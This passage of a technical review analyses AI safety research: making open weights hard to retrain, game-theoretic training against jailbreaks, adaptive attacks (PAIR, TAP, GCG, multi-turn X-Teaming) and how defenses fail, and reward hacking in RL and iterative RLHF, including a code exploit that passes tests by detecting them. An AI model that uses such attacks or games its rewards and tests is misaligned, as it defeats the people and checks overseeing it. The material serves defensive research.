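DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest. If this trend continued, large models could become much harder to retrain. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining data, and attackers eventually undid every method. The experiments also didn't test models with rescaled weights, so part of the delay might disappear, as the filtered model's did.

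The figures for document filtering look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because the two studies use different targets. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer expert questions. Retraining times are therefore hard to interpret unless the target is also stated.

Token filtering removes individual medical words and passages from a document and keeps the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a 7,000-fold slowdown for a model with 1.8 billion weights, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. These numbers compare pretraining compute, so an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with one 7,000th of the compute. They don't mean that an attack takes 7,000 times as long,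 because a model can be very bad at a subject and still learn it quickly. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, token filtering only about doubled the length of the attack compared with document filtering. Rathi and Radford also find their filtered models ten times more robust to malicious fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

### Making each step more expensive

Researchers at Apple tried to raise the cost of each training step as well as the number of steps. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) define the cost of adapting a model $g$ to a performance level $p$ as the cheapest way to get there:

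$$C(g \to p) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} C(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{perf}(a(g)) \ge p$$

A lock with factor $\kappa$ makes retraining take at least $\kappa$ times as much compute as it did for the original model, while keeping the model about as useful as before. This compute includes any search for good settings, and the attacker knows how the defense works.

They doubt that a developer can build a strong lock by changing the weights alone. An informed attacker can detect and reverse the known ways of rescaling a network. If the developer instead searches for weights that resist training, the search must use the same kind of optimization that the weights are supposed to defeat. They ran such a search in a small image network with 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, and no run found weights as resistant as those that simple rescaling produces.

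The DLR-Lock method changes the model's architecture. Running a model requires only a forward pass, which can discard each intermediate result after using it. Training also requires a backward pass, which uses those results again, so they must be stored or recomputed. DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block with a stack of more than 140 thin layers that together have about as many weights as the original block, and trains the stack to imitate that block. The new model has far more intermediate results to store, and its unusual depth makes standard fine-tuning less stable.

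In the main test, on Qwen3-0.6B, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its lowest loss on Wikipedia text as the original needed to reach that same loss. Training the locked model also requires recomputing intermediate results to fit in memory, which adds a third to the computation per token. Together, these multiply the computation needed by 6.4, however well the attacker optimizes the code. In the test, the locked model took 109 times as many GPU-hours, but Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the difference for an attacker with optimized software. The locked model never reached the original's lowest loss at any of the four learning rates they tried.

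The lock also has drawbacks for ordinary users. The locked model's score on MMLU fell from 40.3 to 36.8 percent, and its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 55.9 to 50.7 percent. With the deepest version of the lock, the larger Qwen3-8B took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long to process a prompt, depending on the prompt's length. Like SpecDef, the lock makes all fine-tuning harder, including harmless fine-tuning.

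An attacker can also convert the locked blocks back into ordinary ones by training new blocks to imitate them. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as locking the model did, and more if the attacker lacks data similar to the developer's. The conversion isn't worth it for a single fine-tuning job. But the locking run used only about 2 billion tokens in its first stage and 0.8 billion in its second, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. If one attacker does that much training and shares the unlocked model, everyone else can avoid the factor $\kappa$.

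## Prompt attacks: the order of moves and the equilibrium guarantees

When a company hosts its own model, attackers can't access the weights, so they have to find prompts that make the unmodified model misbehave. Researchers disagree about who leads in this game. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, by Zhengye Han and Quanyan Zhu, makes the defender the leader, while *MAGIC*, by Wen, He and colleagues (2026), has the attacker move first.

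### Policies and responses

The developer moves first when it fixes a policy, before any prompt arrives, and again each time that policy responds to a prompt. A conversation alternates between prompts and responses. Wen and colleagues pair each prompt with the response that follows it, so the attacker goes first, while Han and Zhu pair each response with the prompt that follows it, so the defender goes first.

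Their pairing highlights what a reply lets the attacker do next. In one of their examples, an attacker asks the model to play a character who likes explosives. The model declines and offers a safety tip instead. The attacker then asks how the character would explain part of the tip. A flat refusal would have given the attacker less material for the next prompt.

In a zero-sum game, the order of prompt and response matters less than it seems to. Let $r(x,y)$ be the defender's reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let a policy $\pi$ assign a response $\pi(x)$ to every prompt. Then

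$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{x}\, r(x,\pi(x)) = \min_{x}\, \max_{y}\, r(x,y)$$

On the left side, the developer commits to a policy and the attacker picks the worst prompt for it. On the right side, the attacker picks a prompt and the developer picks the best response. The two sides are equal because a policy can contain the best response to every prompt. A neural network may not be able to represent that policy, since the same weights produce all its responses and a change that improves one can make another worse. The developer then has to compromise between prompts before it knows which ones will arrive, so in practice it is a leader even when the model responds after the attacker has chosen a prompt.

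### Looking one prompt ahead

Han and Zhu give the attacker a payoff of 1 and the defender −1 for a jailbreak, and both get 0 otherwise. Solving this game exactly would require working backwards from every way a conversation could end, so they use a local condition instead. Let $\bar v(h)$ be the average success rate of prompts similar to the latest one in conversation $h$. If the latest prompt has failed and $\bar v(h) \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, they call this a local $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

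An average is a weak test. If one of a hundred similar prompts works, $\bar v$ is only 0.01, but an attacker who tries all hundred succeeds. An ordinary equilibrium is a stronger test because even the attacker's best alternative must fail.

The Purple Agent defense simulates an attacker's search from the current conversation. It stores every prompt that caused a jailbreak, in the simulation or in reality, and blocks new prompts that are very similar to any of them. On the language model DeepSeek-V3, over 200 rounds, the defense reduced the average number of jailbreaks from 79.0 to 39.4 for the stronger of two search attacks and from 54.4 to 13.3 for the weaker one. On Llama-3.1-70B, over 100 rounds, it reduced the stronger attack's average only from 33.8 to 27.2.

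Anyone who needs just one harmful answer would still succeed easily. The test attacks also use the same kind of search that the Purple Agent simulates, which favors the defense. Because the payoffs don't reward helping users, a defender that blocks every prompt gets the best possible score. Since the Purple Agent blocks few prompts, Han and Zhu conclude that it is precise, but a test on harmless prompts would be better evidence.

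### The Self-RedTeam theorem

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt to make it more deceptive, the defender answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge model scores the exchange. The paper proves that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt.

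In the theorem, the judge's reward is −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The defender maximizes the average reward and the attacker minimizes it. Let $V^*$ be the average at equilibrium. The proof takes two steps:

1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns at least 0 on any prompt. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so $V^* \ge 0$.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one particular prompt $x$ every time. It can't gain by switching either, so the average reward on $x$ is at least $V^*$.

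Together, these give

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot|x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;\ge\; V^* \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

If the defender's equilibrium policy $\pi_D^*$ always gives the same response to the same prompt, that response must be safe, because an unsafe one would earn −1.

The second step relies on zero-sum payoffs, because an attacker with other goals might ignore a prompt that works. In training, both players also receive rewards for following a format, and the attacker receives one for preserving the seed prompt's intent. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on which policies each player may use, which keeps the game zero-sum. But one limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless prompts, which rules out the refuse-everything policy in the first step. The proof then needs another permitted policy that is safe on every prompt.

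The first step also requires that a refusal never earn less than zero. In training, the defender gains or loses $r_{\text{harm}}$ depending on whether its response is safe, and gains or loses $r_{\text{refusal}}$ depending on whether it was right to refuse. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore earns $r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{refusal}}$. MAGIC sets the same two rewards to 1 and 0.5, so a refusal always earns at least 0.5. If the two values were swapped, refusing a harmless prompt would earn −0.5 and the proof would fail.

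The theorem also relies on the judge to classify answers as safe or harmful, so the equilibrium can include a harmful answer that the judge mistakes for a harmless one. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and testing with another, and safety still improved on most measures. This is good evidence against overfitting to a single judge, though two judges can make the same mistakes.

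The attacker in the proof can send any prompt, while the attacker in training rewrites prompts from a fixed collection and is penalized for straying far from its original way of writing. The guarantee covers only the prompts that the attacker in training could produce.

Finally, training has to reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that it will. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such training goes wrong, each of which makes the other worse. The attacker settles on a few tricks that earn high rewards, and the defender forgets how to handle attacks it no longer sees. Even in Self-RedTeam, where self-play made the attacks more varied, the attacker used the equivalent of only 4.6 equally common tactics out of a list of 35.

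Yu and colleagues give the attacker a bonus reward for trying neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. They also keep testing the defender on old attacks, especially those that still seem dangerous or that they have rarely retested. They report better resistance to unfamiliar attacks with no loss of general ability. But the bonus makes the game general-sum, so the second step of the proof no longer applies. *GPT-Red* (2026) addresses the lack of variety by training one attacker against several different defenders at once.

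### Prompts that nobody sends at equilibrium

A language model usually draws its responses at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In that case the Self-RedTeam theorem bounds only the average reward on each prompt, and some responses can be unsafe even when the average is good.

Suppose there are two prompts, A and B. The defender's best response to A scores 0.1. On B, the defender gives a safe answer worth 1 nine times in ten and an unsafe answer worth −1 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.8. The attacker wants the defender's average score to be low, so it always sends A. The defender then gains nothing by improving its answers to B. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the model would still answer B unsafely one time in ten.

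If a real attacker sends B 20 times, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 0.88.

MAGIC rules out this outcome by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. Wen and colleagues assume that every prompt has a refusal or other safe response with a reward of at least 0, so the best available reward on any prompt is also at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave a response with a lower reward than the best, it could raise its average reward by dropping that response. Every response it gives must therefore earn the best available reward. Since that reward is at least 0, the response is safe. In the example, the defender has to stop giving the unsafe answer to B.

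This proof doesn't use the attacker's payoff, so it also works in general-sum games such as DACE's. The theorem is stronger than Self-RedTeam's, but most of that strength comes from its premise. If safe responses are always best, a defender that gives only best responses to every possible prompt must be safe. The hard part is training such a defender, and the trained attacker helps only by finding prompts on which the defender still falls short. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so it can come close to giving only best responses but can't fully achieve it.

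### Attackers and defenders with different objectives

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The attacker wants errors and the defender wants to avoid them, so their goals are exactly opposed. But an image is either misclassified or not, so gradient methods can't optimize the error directly. Standard adversarial training therefore has both sides use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

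This works for the defender, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor), and pushing down an upper bound pushes down the error. An attacker who raises the bound may not cause any errors. Suppose an attacker can choose between two altered images in a problem with three classes:

| | Correct class | Wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
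| Image 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.92 | −0.10 | Correct |
| Image 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Error |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks image 1, which the network still gets right, and wrongly concludes that the network is robust. Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximize the margin instead, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. They compute it from the network's raw scores, but probabilities would give the same sign. A positive margin always means an error, and if the highest possible margin isn't positive, no attack can succeed. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, so the problem is bilevel, with a different objective for each side.

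In standard adversarial training on a common image dataset, accuracy under attack peaked at 46.7 percent and fell to 39.9 percent by the end of training. With the new method, it peaked at 45.7 percent and ended at 45.4 percent. The peaks are about the same, so the method mainly removes the need to stop training at the right moment. The margin attack may be the more useful result. On nine leading robust classifiers, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that requires much more computation.

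Some attacks on language models have the same weakness as the cross-entropy attacker. They search for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin its response agreeably, but the response can still turn into a refusal or nonsense.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, go further and give the two sides different goals. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. When the seed prompt is harmful, the defender should deflect it by offering safe, related information, and when it is harmless, the defender should help. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would win whenever the defender failed at this, so it could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. A simplified scoring for a harmful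 request shows the difference:

| Defender's response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker is rewarded as much for eliciting gibberish as for eliciting compliance, and Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes its task too easy. The defender then trains on attacks that nobody would want to carry out.

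AdvGame also penalizes each player for moving away from a reference model. If policies can assign any probabilities, the defender's best policy for a reward $R$ is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the AdvGame experiments, lowering a response's reward by 1 makes its odds about 22,000 times smaller. The attacker's best policy has the same form, and Paulus and colleagues show that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The attacker has some chance of sending every prompt that its reference model might write and that keeps the seed's meaning, so the defender can't ignore a prompt like B. The penalty also keeps the probability of unsafe responses above zero, so AdvGame can't have a guarantee as strict as MAGIC's.

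### What the training achieved

All three methods make models safer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests on Qwen2.5-7B from 86.4 to 48.9 percent. Wen and colleagues, using a different judge, measured 70.1 percent for the original model, 44.2 for Self-RedTeam and 19.8 for MAGIC. Paulus and colleagues, with a third judge, measured 69.6 percent for the original, 41.1 for Self-RedTeam and 8.5 for AdvGame.

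Those requests were written in advance. A harder test lets the attack adapt to the model. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly in light of the target's replies, while GCG uses the target's gradients to find a string of text that needn't be readable. The attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, were:

| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
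| PAIR, MAGIC's tests | 44.4 | 31.9 | 25.3 |
| TAP, MAGIC's tests | 63.8 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| GCG, MAGIC's tests | 43.9 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| PAIR, AdvGame's tests | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP, AdvGame's tests | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG, AdvGame's tests | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

AdvGame does very well against PAIR and TAP but slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG. Its training attacker writes only natural language, so the defender never trained against unreadable strings like GCG's. One would expect this result when the real attacker has a larger choice set than the training attacker.

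AdvGame's lead may also be partly due to compute. Paulus and colleagues allowed each training run up to 48 hours on 16 H200 processors, whereas a Self-RedTeam run took 2 to 4 hours on four of them. AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways at once. One version of AdvGame keeps the separate weights and the non-zero-sum goals but has the judge score each response on its own, as Self-RedTeam does. Ready-made attacks from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded 14.9 percent of the time against this version, compared with 16.8 percent against Self-RedTeam. For WildJailbreak's attacks, the rates were 22.3 and 41.1 percent. The full method, which has the judge compare two responses and smooths the weights over time, lowered the rates to 4.7 percent on HarmBench and 8.5 percent on WildJailbreak.

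How much does it help to train the attacker? The evidence is mixed:

- In Self-RedTeam, a version of Qwen2.5-14B that trained only on fixed attacks let through 50.5 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, and the self-play version let through 37.2 percent. On another collection of jailbreaks, called DAN, the two were about equal.
- In MAGIC, freezing the attacker actually lowered the WildJailbreak rate from 19.8 to 12.7 percent. But that model answered only 81.2 percent of a set of harmless questions, compared with 94.5 percent for full MAGIC.
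- In AdvGame, freezing the attacker raised the HarmBench rate only from 4.7 to 5.1 percent, and the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5 to 16.6 percent. Removing either the paired comparisons or the smoothing did more damage.

So an opponent that adapts during training seems to help, sometimes mostly by keeping the model useful, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. Training with these games can also make a model less helpful to honest users. AdvGame's version of Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9 percent of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, down from 98.8 percent before training.

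### Attackers who keep trying

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defenses, with success rates above 90 percent against most of them. MAGIC shows a similar weakness against X-Teaming, in which a language model plans attacks over several turns. Each attempt against the MAGIC version of Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 43.0 percent of the time. When the attacker tried ten strategies for each harmful request, at least one worked for 85.4 percent of requests, compared with 94.9 percent for the original model. Training therefore made little difference to an attacker with ten tries.

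*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, measures how persistence affects the success of attacks on AI agents, which read outside content and take actions. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. The attacker, itself a language model, sees the defender's earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender treats every message as the start of a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time on the first turn and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time over 15 rounds.

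Repetition alone could explain much of the rise, even if the attackers did not adapt. If every round had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be 14 percent. Either way, a test that stops after one turn badly underestimates the risk.

The choice of attacker and scenario also matters. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.4 (11.1 percent), but in one scenario they succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and only 7 percent against GPT-5.4. An attacker who can choose the scenario will pick the one where the defender is weakest.

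### When the provider can answer back

A defender with no memory behaves like a published model, because its policy stays fixed however many attacks it faces. A provider that hosts a model can remember failed attempts, suspend accounts, randomize its defenses and replace the model. In a zero-sum game, these options can't hurt a provider that uses them well, since it could always choose not to use them.

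Suspensions limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a suspension with probability $q$. The chance that an account gets a harmful answer before losing access is

$$\frac{p}{p+q-pq}$$

With $p$ at 0.1 and $q$ at 0.5, the attacker has an 18 percent chance of success per account, compared with 88 percent for 20 unhindered attempts. The attacker needs an average of 5.5 accounts to succeed, so the strength of the defense depends on how hard accounts are to get. Wrongful suspensions also harm legitimate customers. If the monitor wrongly suspends an account after one in every thousand harmless requests, a customer who makes a thousand requests has a 63 percent chance of losing the account.

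In a general-sum game, the freedom to decide later can weaken the provider. Each suspension loses a customer, so after a failed attack the provider may prefer not to suspend the account. Attackers who expect this have little reason to stop. Suspending accounts automatically solves the problem by committing the provider to a rule about accounts, though it can still change the model. MAGIC's subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats like suspension unless carrying them out is also the best choice at the time.

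Randomizing the defense can make one attack less successful and another more so. SmoothLLM, which Wen and colleagues compared with MAGIC, makes ten copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. On Qwen2.5-7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 43.9 to 20.0 percent, probably because GCG's strings stop working when a few characters change. But the success rate of AutoDAN, which writes readable prompts, rose from 47.8 to 62.2 percent.

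A provider can monitor only the prompts it receives, and attackers can do much of their searching on other models. HarmBench's ready-made attacks were developed against a collection of open models, yet they succeeded 31.6 percent of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker who prepares this way sends the provider only the finished prompt, so the provider may see no failed attempts.

The provider can also repair the model each time someone finds a weakness. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this is enough. In their game, the provider is still the leader, but it commits to a budget for finding and fixing weaknesses rather than to a fixed model. The attacker then decides how hard to search for them.

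They first suppose that there are $N$ possible attacks. In every round, the provider has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of discovering each attack that still works. It repairs whatever it discovers, and repairs last. The chance that any attack still works after $t$ rounds is then at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$. To bring this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$t \ge \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

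With a million attacks, a 1 percent chance of discovery per round and $\delta$ at 1 percent, this comes to 1,843 rounds. A thousand times as many attacks would add only about 690 rounds, while halving the chance of discovery would double the time. The provider should therefore worry more about attacks its testers rarely find than about how many attacks exist.

The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because the model accepts longer prompts or gains new tools. Each attack still gets repaired eventually, but there may always be others left. Suppose the provider repairs one attack per round from an endless list. The hundredth attack stops working in round 100, but an attacker who arrives in that round can use the hundred-and-first.

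The assumption that repairs last is also hard to guarantee in a language model. Training against new attacks can reopen old weaknesses, which is the forgetting that Yu and colleagues describe. A provider would have to retest old attacks after every update, and even then it could confirm repairs only against the attacks it had kept.

Majumdar and Chavan find that, depending on the costs, the provider may do best to invest in discovery, repair, both or neither. Faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. This helps when an attacker controls an agent and can keep doing damage, but not when the attacker wanted a single dangerous answer and already has it.

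## Reward hacking: designer first or policy first

When training a model with reinforcement learning, a developer writes the follower's objective, which isn't possible when the follower is a prompt attacker. Reward hacking still happens because the reward the developer can write down or learn from raters isn't quite what the developer wants. The damage depends on how hard the policy optimizes that reward and whether the reward stays fixed as it does.

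### When a higher reward means a worse policy

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns and $J_u(\pi)$ its average value to the designer. The reward is hackable over a set of policies, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, if two of those policies satisfy

$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_u(\pi) > J_u(\pi')$$

Whether such a pair exists depends on which policies the set contains. In the house with three rooms, a reward that ignored only the kitchen was safe as long as each robot cleaned a fixed set of rooms, but it is not safe if robots can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a reward of 0 and has a true value of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, earns a higher reward, 0.5, but has a lower true value, also 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all randomized policies, a reward avoids such reversals only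 if it ranks every policy exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two is the same for every policy.

Language models sample their responses, so almost any imperfect reward for them is hackable in this sense. That doesn't mean training will produce the worse policy. To predict whether it will, the designer needs to know the policy's best response to the reward.

### How the policy responds to a fixed reward

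Suppose the designer moves first and fixes a reward $r$, and the policy maximizes its average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a base policy $\pi_0$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't help, so $r(y) - \beta \ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ must be the same for every response $y$. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula that also described AdvGame's players:

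$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

There is only one such policy, so the designer doesn't have to worry about ties.

Consider a prompt with three possible responses. A good one has a base probability of 0.50 and a reward of 1, and an ordinary one has a base probability of 0.49 and a reward of 0. The third is an exploit, such as a program that passes its tests by detecting them, with a base probability of 0.01 and a reward of 4 from the reward model. The true values of the three responses are 1, 0 and −1, respectively.

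| Training | Good | Ordinary | Exploit | Average reward, before any cap | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 59% | 35% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 57% | 20% | 23% | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 11% | 1% | 88% | 3.62 | −0.77 |
| $\beta = 0.5$, reward capped at 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 0.94 | 0.85 |

A little optimization helps, because at first most of the gain comes from replacing ordinary responses with good ones. More optimization raises the reward further but makes the policy worse than it was before training. The exploit starts out 1/50 as likely as the good response, and training multiplies that ratio by $e^{3/\beta}$, which is about 20 at $\beta = 1$ and 403 at $\beta = 0.5$.

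With the cap, the two responses earn the same reward, so the odds stay at 1 to 50 and the exploit's share can't go above 2 percent, however small $\beta$ is. This works because the designer knows that no response deserves more than 1, and because the exploit was rare to begin with. If the base policy wrote exploits as often as good responses, the policy trained with the cap would too.

### Choosing the reward in advance

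A designer who can predict the policy's response could choose a different reward instead of handing over the learned one and adjusting $\beta$. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) solves this Stackelberg game. The designer has a learned score $u$ for what the user wants, and can give the policy any reward $r$ between 0 and a bound $B$. The policy's best response is $\pi_r$, and the designer chooses $r$ to maximize $\bar u$, the average of $u$ under $\pi_r$.

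Differentiating the formula for the best response shows what a small increase in one response's reward does:

$$\frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_r(y)\,\big[u(y) - \bar u\big]$$

The increase helps if the response scores above the current average and hurts if it scores below. The designer should therefore give the full reward $B$ to every response above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold is different for each prompt and equals the policy's average score under this same reward.

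Exaggerating the user's values in the reward can be useful because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the base policy. In Wang and colleagues' example, the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent. A user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta = 1$ and these values as the rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23 percent. With rewards of 0 and 3, it rises to 69 percent, and the user's average value increases from 1.23 to 1.69.

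But the designer in this game maximizes a learned score, which may be wrong. The bound protects against errors in the score, but the optimal shape can amplify them. Suppose $u$ is the flawed reward from the three-response example and $\beta$ is 0.5. With $B = 1$, the threshold is 0.94, so the good response and the exploit both get 1 and the exploit's share is 2 percent, as with the cap. With $B = 2$, the threshold rises to 1.75 and only the exploit exceeds it. The exploit's share is then 36 percent, compared with 12 percent if the designer caps the original reward at 2.

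Wang and colleagues tested a smoothed version of the threshold, estimated from ten sampled responses per prompt, with two methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. Both methods use a reward to steer a model's choice of each next token without changing its weights. On one set of prompts, Qwen3-8B scored 2.95 without steering. Shaping the reward this way raised the average score from 3.26 to 3.40 with ARGS and from 3.10 to 3.37 with controlled decoding. A plain cap gave 3.29 with ARGS but only 2.96 with controlled decoding, probably because it erased the differences in reward among the best responses.

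These averages come from the same learned score that the method maximizes, so they can't show whether the method exploits flaws in that score. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their method's responses with those from the unshaped methods. On average, GPT-4 rated their method's responses at least as good 66.8 percent of the time. This is some evidence against severe hacking, though the figure includes ties.

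### Letting the policy lead

Developers often use iterative training, in which they collect new ratings of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and then train the policy again. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy as the leader in this loop and the retrained reward model as the follower.

A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose the policy chooses only the length $y$ of its answers, in hundreds of words, and an answer's true value is $4y - y^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can learn only a score proportional to length, $wy$. Raters score the current answers accurately, and retraining then sets $w = 4 - y$ to match those scores.

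A policy that treats the reward model as fixed sees that each extra unit of length earns $w$. It keeps writing longer answers as long as $w$ is positive, and stops at 400 words, where $w = 0$ and the answers are worthless. A policy that anticipates the retraining takes the full derivative of its reward:

$$\frac{d(wy)}{dy} = w + y\,\frac{dw}{dy} = (4-y) - y$$

This is zero at $y = 2$, the length with the highest true value. The 400-word outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the 200-word outcome is the Stackelberg solution. The reward model correctly scores the 400-word answers at zero, but it also gives every other length a zero, so the policy cannot raise its reward by changing length.

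Gauthier and colleagues derive the same extra term for a policy with weights $\theta$ and a reward model with weights $\phi$. If $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the retrained reward model and $J$ the policy's objective, the hypergradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J$$

Ordinary training uses only $\nabla_\theta J$. The rest, which they call the parameter-steering gradient, describes how the policy's responses change the reward model that will later score it. With implicit differentiation, they rewrite it as a correction to the reward of each response:

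$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - g^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi \ell(y)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the reward model's loss on the response $y$, $H$ is the Hessian of its total loss, and $g$ is the average gradient of the policy's scores. If the policy generates $y$ slightly more often, retraining moves $\phi$ in the direction $-H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(y)$. Multiplying this by $g$ gives the resulting change in the policy's average score.

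With a squared-error loss, $\nabla_\phi \ell(y)$ is $(r(y)-u(y))\,\nabla_\phi r(y)$, where $u$ is the true value. The correction therefore tends to be negative for responses the reward model overrates and positive for those it underrates. Without it, the policy moves toward overrated responses. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy is moving toward other responses that are rare in the reward model's training data and may be overrated too. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

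Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds $\gamma$ times the correction to the policy's reward. Since $H$ is too large to invert for a real network, they replace the correction with

$$-\big(r(y)-u(y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(y) \rVert^2$$

The replacement makes the choice of $\gamma$ important. In the length example, $\gamma = 0.25$ gives exactly 200 words, but $\gamma = 0.1$ gives about 250 and $\gamma = 1$ gives about 140. The replacement also requires the true value $u$, which a developer wouldn't normally have for every response. A second version estimates the error from the change in a response's score between one retraining and the next. If the score fell, the reward model had probably overrated the response.

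### Testing the correction

In simulations with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary iterative training first moved toward the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Gauthier and colleagues also found two simpler remedies. Using a larger reward model largely eliminated the collapse, as did retraining the reward model on everything the policy had produced instead of only its recent output. Both remedies fit the length example, where a reward model that could learn a curve and had data on short answers would have pulled the policy back.

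They then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters, and preferred responses that it found more probable. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

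| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true values, ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction with estimated errors, ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction with true values, correction with estimated errors | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The first comparison isn't quite fair, because that version consults the simulated rater about all eight candidates, while ordinary training consults it only about the chosen one. The second is a better test of the idea, but its result is weak. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. They ran each method with one random seed. No comparison includes the policy before training, so the experiment can't show that ordinary training caused a collapse that the correction prevented.

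### Which order fits a real pipeline

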